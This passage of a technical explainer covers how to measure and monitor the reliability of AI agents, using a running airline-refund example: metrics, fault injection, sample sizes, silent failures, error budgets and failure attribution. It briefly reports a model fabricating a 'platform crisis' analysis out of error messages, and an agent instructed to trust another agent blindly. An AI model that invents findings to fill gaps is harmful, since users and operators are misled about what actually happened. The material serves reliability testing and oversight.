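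| | Mix of actions | 1 − the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 − the average share of actions to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and similar measures |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with injected faults / normal success rate, at most 1 |
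| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Wording | The same ratio with rephrased requests |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, among runs with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a successful run has a higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
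| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 − the average severity where the agent broke a rule, counting 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high |

Agent A's outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and agent B's is 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside the success rate.

The two metrics for actions differ when an agent makes the same tool calls in a different order. If one run swaps two neighboring calls out of eight, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1, but the order scores 0.75. The difference matters to an auditor who has to check that the agent always looks up a booking before cancelling it.

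An agent can also be well calibrated but poor at discriminating between right and wrong decisions, or the reverse. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every refund and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help staff choose which refunds to review. If an agent is overconfident but usually more confident when it is right, staff can review the refunds with the lowest confidence.

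The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier metric alone. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of runs would score 0.99 on safety, and averaging that score with other metrics would hide the problem.

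### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are older than the leading models of late 2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline requests from *τ-bench*. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also tested five rephrasings of each task, changed the formats of data and tools, and injected API, authentication and tool-calling faults with 20% probability. To measure confidence, they asked the agent to rate its own work after each task.

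Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured customer-service tasks may make consistent behavior easier, but they don't rule out differences in difficulty or test procedure.

Outcome consistency was low for all models, including the newest. Agents were better at repeating the same mix of actions than the same order. Their token and compute use also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

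Most models coped well with injected faults and changed formats, but rephrasing a request lowered some models' success rates considerably. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination improved on *τ-bench* but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

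The good results with visible faults may not extend to less visible ones. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, agents passed 92% of scenarios in which a tool visibly failed, but only about 48% of those in which it returned bad data. An operator who injects only timeouts and error codes will therefore overestimate an agent's reliability.

The study is also limited by its use of one harness per benchmark and a model to judge safety. With 26 airline tasks, a single task changes a score by almost four percentage points. Five runs per task are too few for the outcome formula, which overstates consistency in small samples. After five runs, Agent A would score 0.49 on average, although its true score is 0.36.

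### Whether a capable agent is automatically reliable

Two models with the same accuracy, if it is below 100%, can differ in reliability as much as agents A and B, so reliability has to be measured separately. Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models would remove this need only if they reached perfect accuracy. An agent that got everything right would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence. Current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep creating harder ones.

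The objection is stronger for agents with high success rates, because of how outcome consistency is calculated. An agent with an average success rate of a must score at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. An airline whose agent gets 99% of refunds right would therefore learn little more from measuring outcome consistency. The reply that harder benchmarks will always exist doesn't help much here, because the airline's refunds don't get harder each year.

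There is still a strong case for measuring robustness and safety separately from accuracy, even where the case for consistency is weaker. An agent can score 99% on the test wording and much less when customers phrase things differently. And if the remaining 1% includes deleted records, the airline still can't release the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organizations set minimum scores for moving an agent from a pilot to production, and higher minimums for agents that act without human review. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still be useful to someone who checks its work.

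### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection saves engineers from waiting for a rare fault to occur naturally, which is slow and, in a live service, dangerous. Early tools simulated hardware faults in processors and memory, and later ones delayed or damaged network traffic. At Netflix, engineers made a practice of disrupting live systems to check that they could cope, which became known as chaos engineering. For an agent, a test has four steps:

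1. Run the tasks without faults, more than once, to find the normal success rate.
2. Choose which calls or messages to damage, in what way and how often, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Check in the trace that each fault actually occurred.
4. Compare the results with fault-free runs on the same inputs.

The third step matters because a run can end before it reaches the planned fault. Zhou and colleagues, who damaged messages between agents, counted a fault only if the trace showed that it had reached the receiving agent. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026; code on GitHub as IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*) also leave out runs in which the fault never occurred. Suppose each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault and a task takes three calls. Only 49% of runs will have a fault, so if overall success falls from 90% to 85%, it has fallen by about ten points in the runs with faults.

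Engineers also need to distinguish test faults from real ones. Iannillo and Owotogbe label each damaged response so that engineers can identify it in the logs, and their tool injects no faults by default. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) covers 275 runs of five systems, with faults in tool calls, model calls, safety checks and messages between agents. In that study, however, the researchers removed such labels before anyone tried to diagnose the faults.

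Three benchmarks show how much measured reliability depends on what the tester breaks. ReliabilityBench damages tool replies and rewords requests, while AgentChaos damages the model's replies. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) damages the instructions, outputs and messages of agents in a team.

| | What was tested | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Two models, two agent designs, 20 tasks | 98.75% success with timeouts only | 84.0% success with faults and reworded requests combined |
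| AgentChaos | Five systems, four models, seven benchmarks | Less than 1 point lost, by a single agent | About 50 points lost, by a chain of agents |
| Jia and colleagues | Three systems, two models, 15 fault types | Over 93% of tasks still solved with repeated or misdirected messages | No tasks still solved after instructions to trust another agent blindly |

Gupta's agents failed more often on reworded requests than under most faults. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original requests, but in only 141 with reworded ones that also contained distractions and corrections. Rate limits caused the most failures of any fault, with 75 successes in 80 runs compared with 79 for timeouts, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A simpler agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The benchmark uses two old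 models and runs each task only twice per condition, which is too little evidence to support Gupta's advice to expect 70% to 80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark.

In AgentChaos, the most harmful fault was a model reply that had been cut short. Harnesses usually detect a server error and retry, but a reply cut off after 30% of its length can look complete. MapCoder, a chain of five agents, lost an average of 48.6 points across the faults on a set of programming problems, while the other three team designs lost 18 to 24. MapCoder lost the most with every model, but the design that lost the least was EvoMAC with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a debate between agents with GPT-5.2, and AutoGen with DeepSeek-V3.2. Tan and colleagues conclude that the ranking of designs is the same for every model, but their figures support this only for MapCoder's last place.

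The single agent in AgentChaos lost only 0.87 points, but it worked on a different benchmark, so the comparison with the teams means little. An agent that solves few tasks even without faults also can't lose many points. Because the averages include faults that affect every model call, such as an expired credential, an operator can't use the averages to predict losses from occasional errors.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia and colleagues tested a system in which one agent answers questions about tables and another checks the answers. They instructed the checker to trust every answer and then inserted mistakes. With GPT-5, the system still solved 6.3% of the tasks it had solved before. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, it solved 70.6%, because that model often ignored the bad instruction and checked anyway. GPT-5 did better when the fault was a false statement given to a team of agents that writes software.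 That team still solved 45.3% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3. A more capable model can therefore be better at catching false information but more vulnerable to a mistake in its own prompt.

Jia and colleagues calculate the share of originally solved tasks that the system still solves under each fault. However, they ran each task only once without faults, so some of the original successes were lucky. If they had repeated agent A's successful tasks without faults, 20% would have failed. Part of the drop they attribute to faults may therefore be ordinary variation, especially for a shopping system that solved only about a third of its tasks without faults. A second set of fault-free runs would show how much. Each of the three systems also had its own type of task, so it is hard to tell whether their designs caused the differences in results.

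### Why identical runs differ

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, but identical runs can still give different results, mainly because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, the total is 101. GPUs add numbers in an order that can depend on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later step then starts from different text.

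Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much agents' scores vary between runs on 500 software-repair tasks. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation and sometimes increased it. It also cut DeepSWE-preview's score in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. An operator who chooses temperature zero for reliability may therefore lower an agent's accuracy without making its results more consistent. In most cases, two runs of the same task diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

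Early differences between runs can grow larger on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes an expense-claim task on which one model's scores varied widely across three runs. In one run, the agent failed one stage but continued with the others and earned 19 of 28 points. Another model scored 0.10 in all three runs, which suggests a consistent mistake.

### How many runs are enough

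If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent will differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty, so a new prompt that seems to gain 3 points may have had no effect. Detecting a real 2-point difference with 80% probability takes about nine full runs of each version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an apparent improvement that shrank to 0.0035 on further testing, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. It notes that the original score was given to three decimal places without repeated runs to show whether those digits were meaningful.

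Nine runs can show that one version is better on those 500 tasks. To show that it is better on tasks like them, the operator needs more tasks. For two agents that succeed at a rate near p, each tested on separate tasks, the number of tasks each needs is roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the difference to detect. Near 80%, this gives about 260 tasks for a difference of ten points and 2,800 for three. Testing both agents on the same tasks usually takes fewer, because differences in difficulty cancel out. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) uses such paired comparisons for small coding agents and tests apparent leads again on new tasks.

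Showing that failures are rare takes far more runs. If an agent fails with probability q, it completes n independent runs without failing with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n. By this "rule of three", an operator who sees no failures in n runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of 99% reliability, the airline needs 300 runs without a failure, and for 99.9% it needs 3,000. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the 99.9% claim requires about 4,700 runs. Even a perfect score on the 26 airline tasks would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 11%.

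The airline can't reach 3,000 by running 30 test refunds a hundred times each, because repeats add less information than new cases. The correction is the same as for judges whose errors overlap. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth 59, and the limit on the failure rate is 5% instead of 0.1%. The correlation is also hard to estimate when there are few failures. In their test on chemical hazard pages, Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 valid results from nine substances and could say only that the effective sample lay somewhere between 9 and 267.

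Pan, Hong and Xie suggest using accelerated testing, in which engineers run products under extra stress to make them fail sooner. For an agent, the stress could be misleading inputs or injected errors. Such tests find weaknesses in fewer runs, but they don't measure how often those weaknesses will cause failures in normal use.

### The mix of requests

A failure rate also depends on what customers ask for. A service's operational profile is the share of each type of request it receives in use. If type i makes up a share w_i of requests and the agent fails on it with probability q_i, the overall failure rate is the sum of w_i × q_i over all types.

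Suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of unflown trips and 20% of partly flown ones. If partly flown trips make up 10% of requests, the overall failure rate is 2.9%. If a storm raised their share to 40%, the failure rate would rise to 8.6%, even though the agent had not changed. A test set with equal numbers of each would give 10.5%, which overstates the failure rate in both cases.

The airline can estimate the profile from its records, but the estimate is uncertain when the record is short. Tunctürk and colleagues express this uncertainty as a range. If m of M logged requests are of one type, its expected share is between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s sets how cautious the estimate is. With s = 2, two partly flown trips among 20 requests give a share between 9% and 18%, while 20 among 200 give a share between 9.9% and 10.9%.

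The types have to depend on something the airline can see when a request arrives, such as whether the customer has already flown. Tunctürk and colleagues grouped substances by their number of hazard codes, which is part of the correct answer. This worked for a test with known answers, but they note that sorting real requests would require a feature visible in advance, such as molecule size.

Rare but risky requests need more tests than their share of traffic would give them. In a sample of 300 ordinary requests, only about 30 would involve partly flown trips. The airline could test 300 of each type and then weight the results by the profile. It can use the same results to work out the failure rate after a storm.

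### Mistakes in the test itself

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in *τ-bench* because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24, such as incorrect answer keys or ambiguous instructions. If every error caused a correct result to count as a failure, a perfect agent would score 52% on all 50 tasks. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for every model Rabanser and colleagues compared.

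Calibration improved as well, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident if the key marks its answer wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times counts as consistent even if the key marks it wrong every time. An operator can find errors in the key by reading the traces of tasks that good agents always fail. The key might be wrong for some of the tasks agent B never solves.

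The harness can change a score far more than run-to-run variation does. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one harness and 34.9% with the other. A model's published score is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in the airline's own harness.

Testers must also decide how to handle failures of their own equipment. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs interrupted by an outside API failure, but it scores runs in which the agent used up the memory. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) repeats runs after an API failure or a container crash. Both rules make sense for comparing agents, since an outage is not evidence of which agent is better. But customers experience outages too. If 5 of 100 test refunds stop because of an outage and 90 of the other 95 succeed, the agent scores 94.7% with the interrupted runs excluded, but only 90% of customers would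 have received their refund. The airline should use 94.7% to compare agents and 90% to decide how many staff it needs to handle the failures.

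## Finding failures that raise no alarm

In spring 2026, a personal assistant built from language models sent its user an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. There was no crisis. Wu, who designed and runs the assistant, traced the report to one malformed character:

1. A nightly job was gathering material from about 290 saved notes. The character made a program stop halfway through writing a request to a model.
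2. The next program received the incomplete request and returned error code 400.
3. A logging function printed the error on the channel that the job read as data. The job therefore stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" in place of material from the notes.
4. A second model call had the task of finding themes in the stored text. The model wrote an analysis that made sense of the error messages.
5. The assistant sent the analysis as its usual digest.

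The job finished normally, so no alarm went off. Adding a single operator to the code fixed the problem by sending log messages to their own channel.

### Twenty-two silent incidents

Wu studied all 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026 that reached production, continued for a time while all automated indicators looked healthy, and received a full written analysis. The system had about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code) and 827 other checks. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

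| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between platforms | 1 | Code worked on the development machine but not on the production one |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program expected three lines per item, so when the model left one out, every later field shifted |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | A provider's quota ran out, but the alert said only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
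| Fabrication by a model | 4 | The "platform crisis" |
| Missed operational steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days |

Wu gives the range of silent periods as 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage in which all three alarms failed. In the 13-hour case, the assistant had saved a note in a file that the surrounding software used as a control setting, so every reply to the user came out blank. The backup failed because the operating system denied it access to the disk. The tools Wu used to investigate were also denied access, and the diagnosis recorded their empty results as normal.

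People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow digest. Unit tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught early never became a silent incident and so wasn't counted.

Wu also audited the first 15 incidents. The existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, and in 12 cases had no category for what went wrong. Wu judged that, for 13 of the 15, guards added afterwards would block at least half of failures of the same class. This is an estimate rather than a count of repeat failures the guards stopped.

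The study covers only one personal system. Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, which also drafted the paper, and used no independent annotators. The study also misses failures that were still undetected when it ended. Wu acknowledges that the 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The incidents are good evidence of how failures stay hidden, but they don't show how common each mechanism is in other systems.

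### When a provider's model gets worse

An agent service can also inherit silent failures from its model provider. In August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Misconfigured servers corrupted output from three models, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The routing error appears to match the first bug in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), which lasted from August 5 to September 4. According to that incident record, detailed reports from users helped identify the bugs.

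Anthropic's own tests missed the decline because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company's postmortem of the incident (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

Averages also hide a fault that affects only some requests. Suppose the refund agent is normally right 95% of the time, but only 85% of the time on the 16% of requests that reach faulty servers. Its overall accuracy falls to 93.4%. By the sample-size formula for comparing two agents, detecting that drop would take about 3,400 checked refunds from before the fault and as many from after it. Comparing the faulty servers with the others would take about 140 from each group, but this requires records of which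 server handled each request.

Three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caused a similar decline in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes them:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7.
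- On March 26, it introduced a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the agent kept losing its reasons for earlier actions. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of tests had shown no harm, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop for two models, which a small test could easily miss. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

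The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, full-system tests and staff's own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause. The bug also stopped sessions from reusing cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A rise in cost per run can therefore be an early sign of a quality problem.

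*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes how the team behind OpenAI's coding agent investigated complaints that did not show up in its main product metrics. The team found several small problems but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, repeatedly shortening the conversation history lowered accuracy, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected under 0.25% of sessions. Engineers made progress after they linked each user report to the exact hardware that had handled the conversation.

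The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user named Fitch describes a change, first shipped on October 1, 2025, that altered the settings passed to programs the agent started. It produced no obvious error message and appeared only in release builds on certain setups. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release.

### Traces that link causes to effects

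In the Claude Code case, an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and concluded that the agent had begun to edit code before researching it (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm all of her claims, but it describes similar symptoms.

To trace a failure back to its cause, engineers need a trace that gives every model call, tool call and message its own identifier, along with the identifier of the event that led to it. An engineer who starts from a wrong refund can then follow the links back from the payment call to the model output that requested it, then to the handoff message and the original booking lookup. Each record also needs the versions of the model, prompt, tools and harness, and the server's identity if the provider discloses it.

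In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test suite for teams of agents using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording software activity. They note that monitoring tools usually cover call counts and token costs but not the details of retries, why an agent failed or how good its output was. In their tests, which agents interacted stayed stable between runs, while the order of calls varied. An alarm for a payment made without any booking lookup would therefore be more useful than one for every unfamiliar order of calls.

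Traces contain customers' private information, so the airline could store the text of conversations separately from the links and version numbers for every run, and let engineers open the text only when a customer reports a problem. This would avoid some of the difficulty Anthropic had, though engineers still couldn't read the conversations of customers who never complained.

### Checks on what actually happened

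A trace can show a successful payment call even if the customer never received the money. The airline can find such cases by comparing its records with outside systems every night:

1. Software lists the refunds reported in the traces and the refunds made by the payment system, and matches them by idempotency key.
2. A refund that appears only in the traces may mean an unpaid customer. One that appears only in the payment system is a payment the agent service didn't record.
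3. For each matched pair, ordinary code recalculates the amount from the booking and the policy, and looks for a second refund on the same booking.
4. For each refused request, the software asks the flight database whether the airline cancelled the flight.

The comparison has to start from a list of everything that should have happened. One of Wu's jobs was written, tested and registered but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule. It left no log for an error search to find. Wu's software now compares the list of registered jobs with the machine's actual schedule.

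Checks can fail silently too. In Wu's system, 67 checks ran empty code for months and reported success each time. Wu discovered this after breaking a rule to test a new check, which didn't catch the violation. The airline can test its own checks by putting a wrong refund into a test account each week and confirming that an alert reaches a person. The alert should not depend on the service it monitors, or an outage may stop it from arriving.

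### Reviewing a sample

Some failures leave every record consistent, such as a misleading explanation to a customer. Someone has to read the output to find them. If a share f of runs has a fault and a reviewer notices it with probability d, a random sample of n runs reveals at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − fd)^n

If a fault occurs in 1% of runs and a reviewer recognizes it 90% of the time, reviewing 300 randomly chosen runs gives about a 93% chance of catching it at least once. If the fault occurs in 0.25% of runs, the upper limit for OpenAI's language bug, the chance is only 53% even if the reviewer never misses it. Raising that to 95% would take about 1,200 runs. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare faults, so the service also needs a way for users to report problems with the trace attached.

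A model can read far more runs than a person, but it also makes mistakes. Wu added a daily model review of the assistant's output that found real faults, including a fabrication. The review also shipped with a bug and wrongly reported that some output had been cut off. Adding more model judges gives limited protection because their errors overlap.

People can correct a model's count by checking part of both piles. Suppose a model reviews 10,000 refunds and flags 600. Staff check 200 of the flagged refunds and find that 60 (30%) are wrong. They also check 400 of the unflagged ones and find 4 wrong (1%). The estimated total is

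600 × 0.30 + 9,400 × 0.01 = 274

or 2.7% of refunds, less than half of the 6% that the model flagged. About a third of the wrong refunds are in the unflagged pile, which staff might otherwise have ignored. But that part of the estimate depends on four cases, and the uncertainty in it alone puts the total anywhere between about 2% and 4%.

### An error budget for correct work

A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for a measured quality of a service over a period. If the airline's SLO counted only replies, a wrong refund would count as a success. The airline therefore needs an SLO for correct completion, such as completing 99% of refund requests correctly in every 30-day period. The remaining 1% is the error budget, which allows 200 failures if there are 20,000 requests in that period.

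The burn rate shows how fast the service is using up the budget:

burn rate = observed failure rate / permitted failure rate

At a failure rate of 0.5%, the burn rate is 0.5, and half the budget remains at the end of the month. By day 10, the service has had 33 failures and has 167 left in its budget. If a new prompt then raises the failure rate to 4%, the service, with about 667 requests a day, produces 27 failures a day and exhausts the budget in just over six days.

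The airline should decide in advance how to respond as the budget is used up. It might stop all prompt changes once half the budget is used, and require a person to approve every refund once none is left. It also needs separate limits for severe failures, because a $5 mistake and a deleted customer record each count as one failure against a budget of 200.

An availability SLO is easy to measure because the harness detects every missing reply. The airline can usually only estimate correct completion. If staff review 500 of the month's 20,000 refunds and find five wrong, the best estimate is 200 failures, which is exactly the budget. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65 to 465, so the airline can't tell whether it met the target. The nightly comparison with outside records helps because it covers every refund, and reviewers can then concentrate on the mistakes it cannot detect.

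### Releasing a new version in stages

A staged release limits the number of customers a bad version can reach. For a new model or prompt, the airline could proceed as follows:

1. Record the exact versions of the model, prompt, tools and harness, and run the test set on the old and new combinations.
2. Run the new version in the shadow of the old one. Both receive the same live requests, but only the old version can act.
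3. Give the new version 5% of customers, chosen at random, and keep each customer on one version throughout a conversation.
4. Compare correct completions, cost, complaints and transfers to staff between the two groups.
5. Raise the share in stages, or return everyone to the old version if the results fall below a limit set in advance.

The third step takes time. The group on the old version is so large that it adds little uncertainty, so the new version needs roughly

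n = 8p(1 − p) / d²

checked requests to reveal a drop of d with 80% probability, half as many as when both groups are the same size. At a success rate near 95%, a ten-point drop takes 38 requests, which 5% of the airline's traffic provides in a little over a day. A three-point drop takes about 420, or 13 days. A release that moves from 5% to everyone overnight would catch only a collapse.

After its problems in spring 2026, Anthropic adopted similar precautions. It promised to use gradual releases and waiting periods for any change that might lower quality, and to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's main prompt. Engineers also remove lines of the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. More of the company's staff will use the same version of Claude Code as customers.

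Comparing versions is harder when many experiments run at once. OpenAI's team removed over 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off for some users, to narrow its search. Even ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, and tests can cover only a few.

A rollback restores the old prompt but doesn't recover money already paid, so the airline has to use the version numbers in its traces to find and recheck every refund the bad version handled. The airline also can't roll back a fault inside its provider's systems. It can detect such a fault by running a fixed set of known cases every day, but the results from a small set are noisy. With 50 cases and a success rate of 80%, chance alone can move the daily score by 11 points in either direction.

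### Which agent and which step caused a failure

Once the airline knows that a refund was wrong, it has to find out why. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed run. A failure can appear at a later step than the one that caused it. In the earlier example of four agents in sequence, the payment agent refunded a partly flown trip because the first agent's message left out a rule.

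Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark for locating the cause of a failure, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method, which had a language model read the logs, identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better than those tested, which date from early 2025, but Pan, Hong and Xie still describe locating faults from traces as difficult in 2026.

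Replaying a run gives stronger evidence than reading it. The engineer restores the saved state before a suspected step, corrects that step and lets the agents continue with simulated tools, so that no real money moves. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction turns the failure into a success. Because a model's output can vary between runs, the engineer should replay the uncorrected version too. If nine of ten corrected replays succeed and only one of ten uncorrected ones does, that step very probably caused the failure. If six of ten succeed without correction, the original failure may have been an unlucky run.

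A single decisive step may still not fully explain a failure. Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into a trigger that starts the failure, an amplifier that spreads it, and a concealer that keeps people from noticing. In the "platform crisis", the malformed character was the trigger and the misdirected log message was the amplifier. Removing one bad character would have left the assistant open to the next one. Wu reports that every repeated failure in the study followed a fix to a single place in the code. In one case, a mistake that Wu had fixed in one program appeared in eight others two days later.

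### Incident records and failure rates

An incident record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the failure and check whether the repair worked. Pan, Hong and Xie list what the logs behind it should contain, and Wu adds how long the failure stayed silent and who noticed it. For the refund agent, the fields could be:

- the request, the trace, and the versions of the model, prompt, tools and harness
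- the information the agent retrieved, its changes to stored data, and any messages between agents
- the permissions checked and any human intervention
- the effects on the outside world and their severity
- when the failure began, when someone noticed, and how
- the cause, the repair, and the result of testing the repair

Such records alone don't give a failure rate, because they leave out the runs that went well. Suppose the airline records 12 incidents in 6,000 requests in June, and 30 incidents in 20,000 requests in July. The count more than doubled, but the rate fell from 0.20% to 0.15%. The number of requests measures exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. For other services, tool calls or hours of work may be a better measure.

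Pan, Hong and Xie studied 479 events in which self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by total events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. Clustered events can also make a trend look more certain than it is. Under the usual assumption that events occur independently, Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. But the events varied about twice as much as that assumption allows, and correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, which left no clear evidence of improvement. Agent failures can cluster too. One faulty prompt may produce fifty wrong refunds in an afternoon, so a record should give both the number of causes and the number of customers affected.

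The airline also has to record how thoroughly it checked for failures. If staff review 2% of refunds in June and 4% in July, they will find about twice as many silent failures per thousand requests even if the agent hasn't changed.
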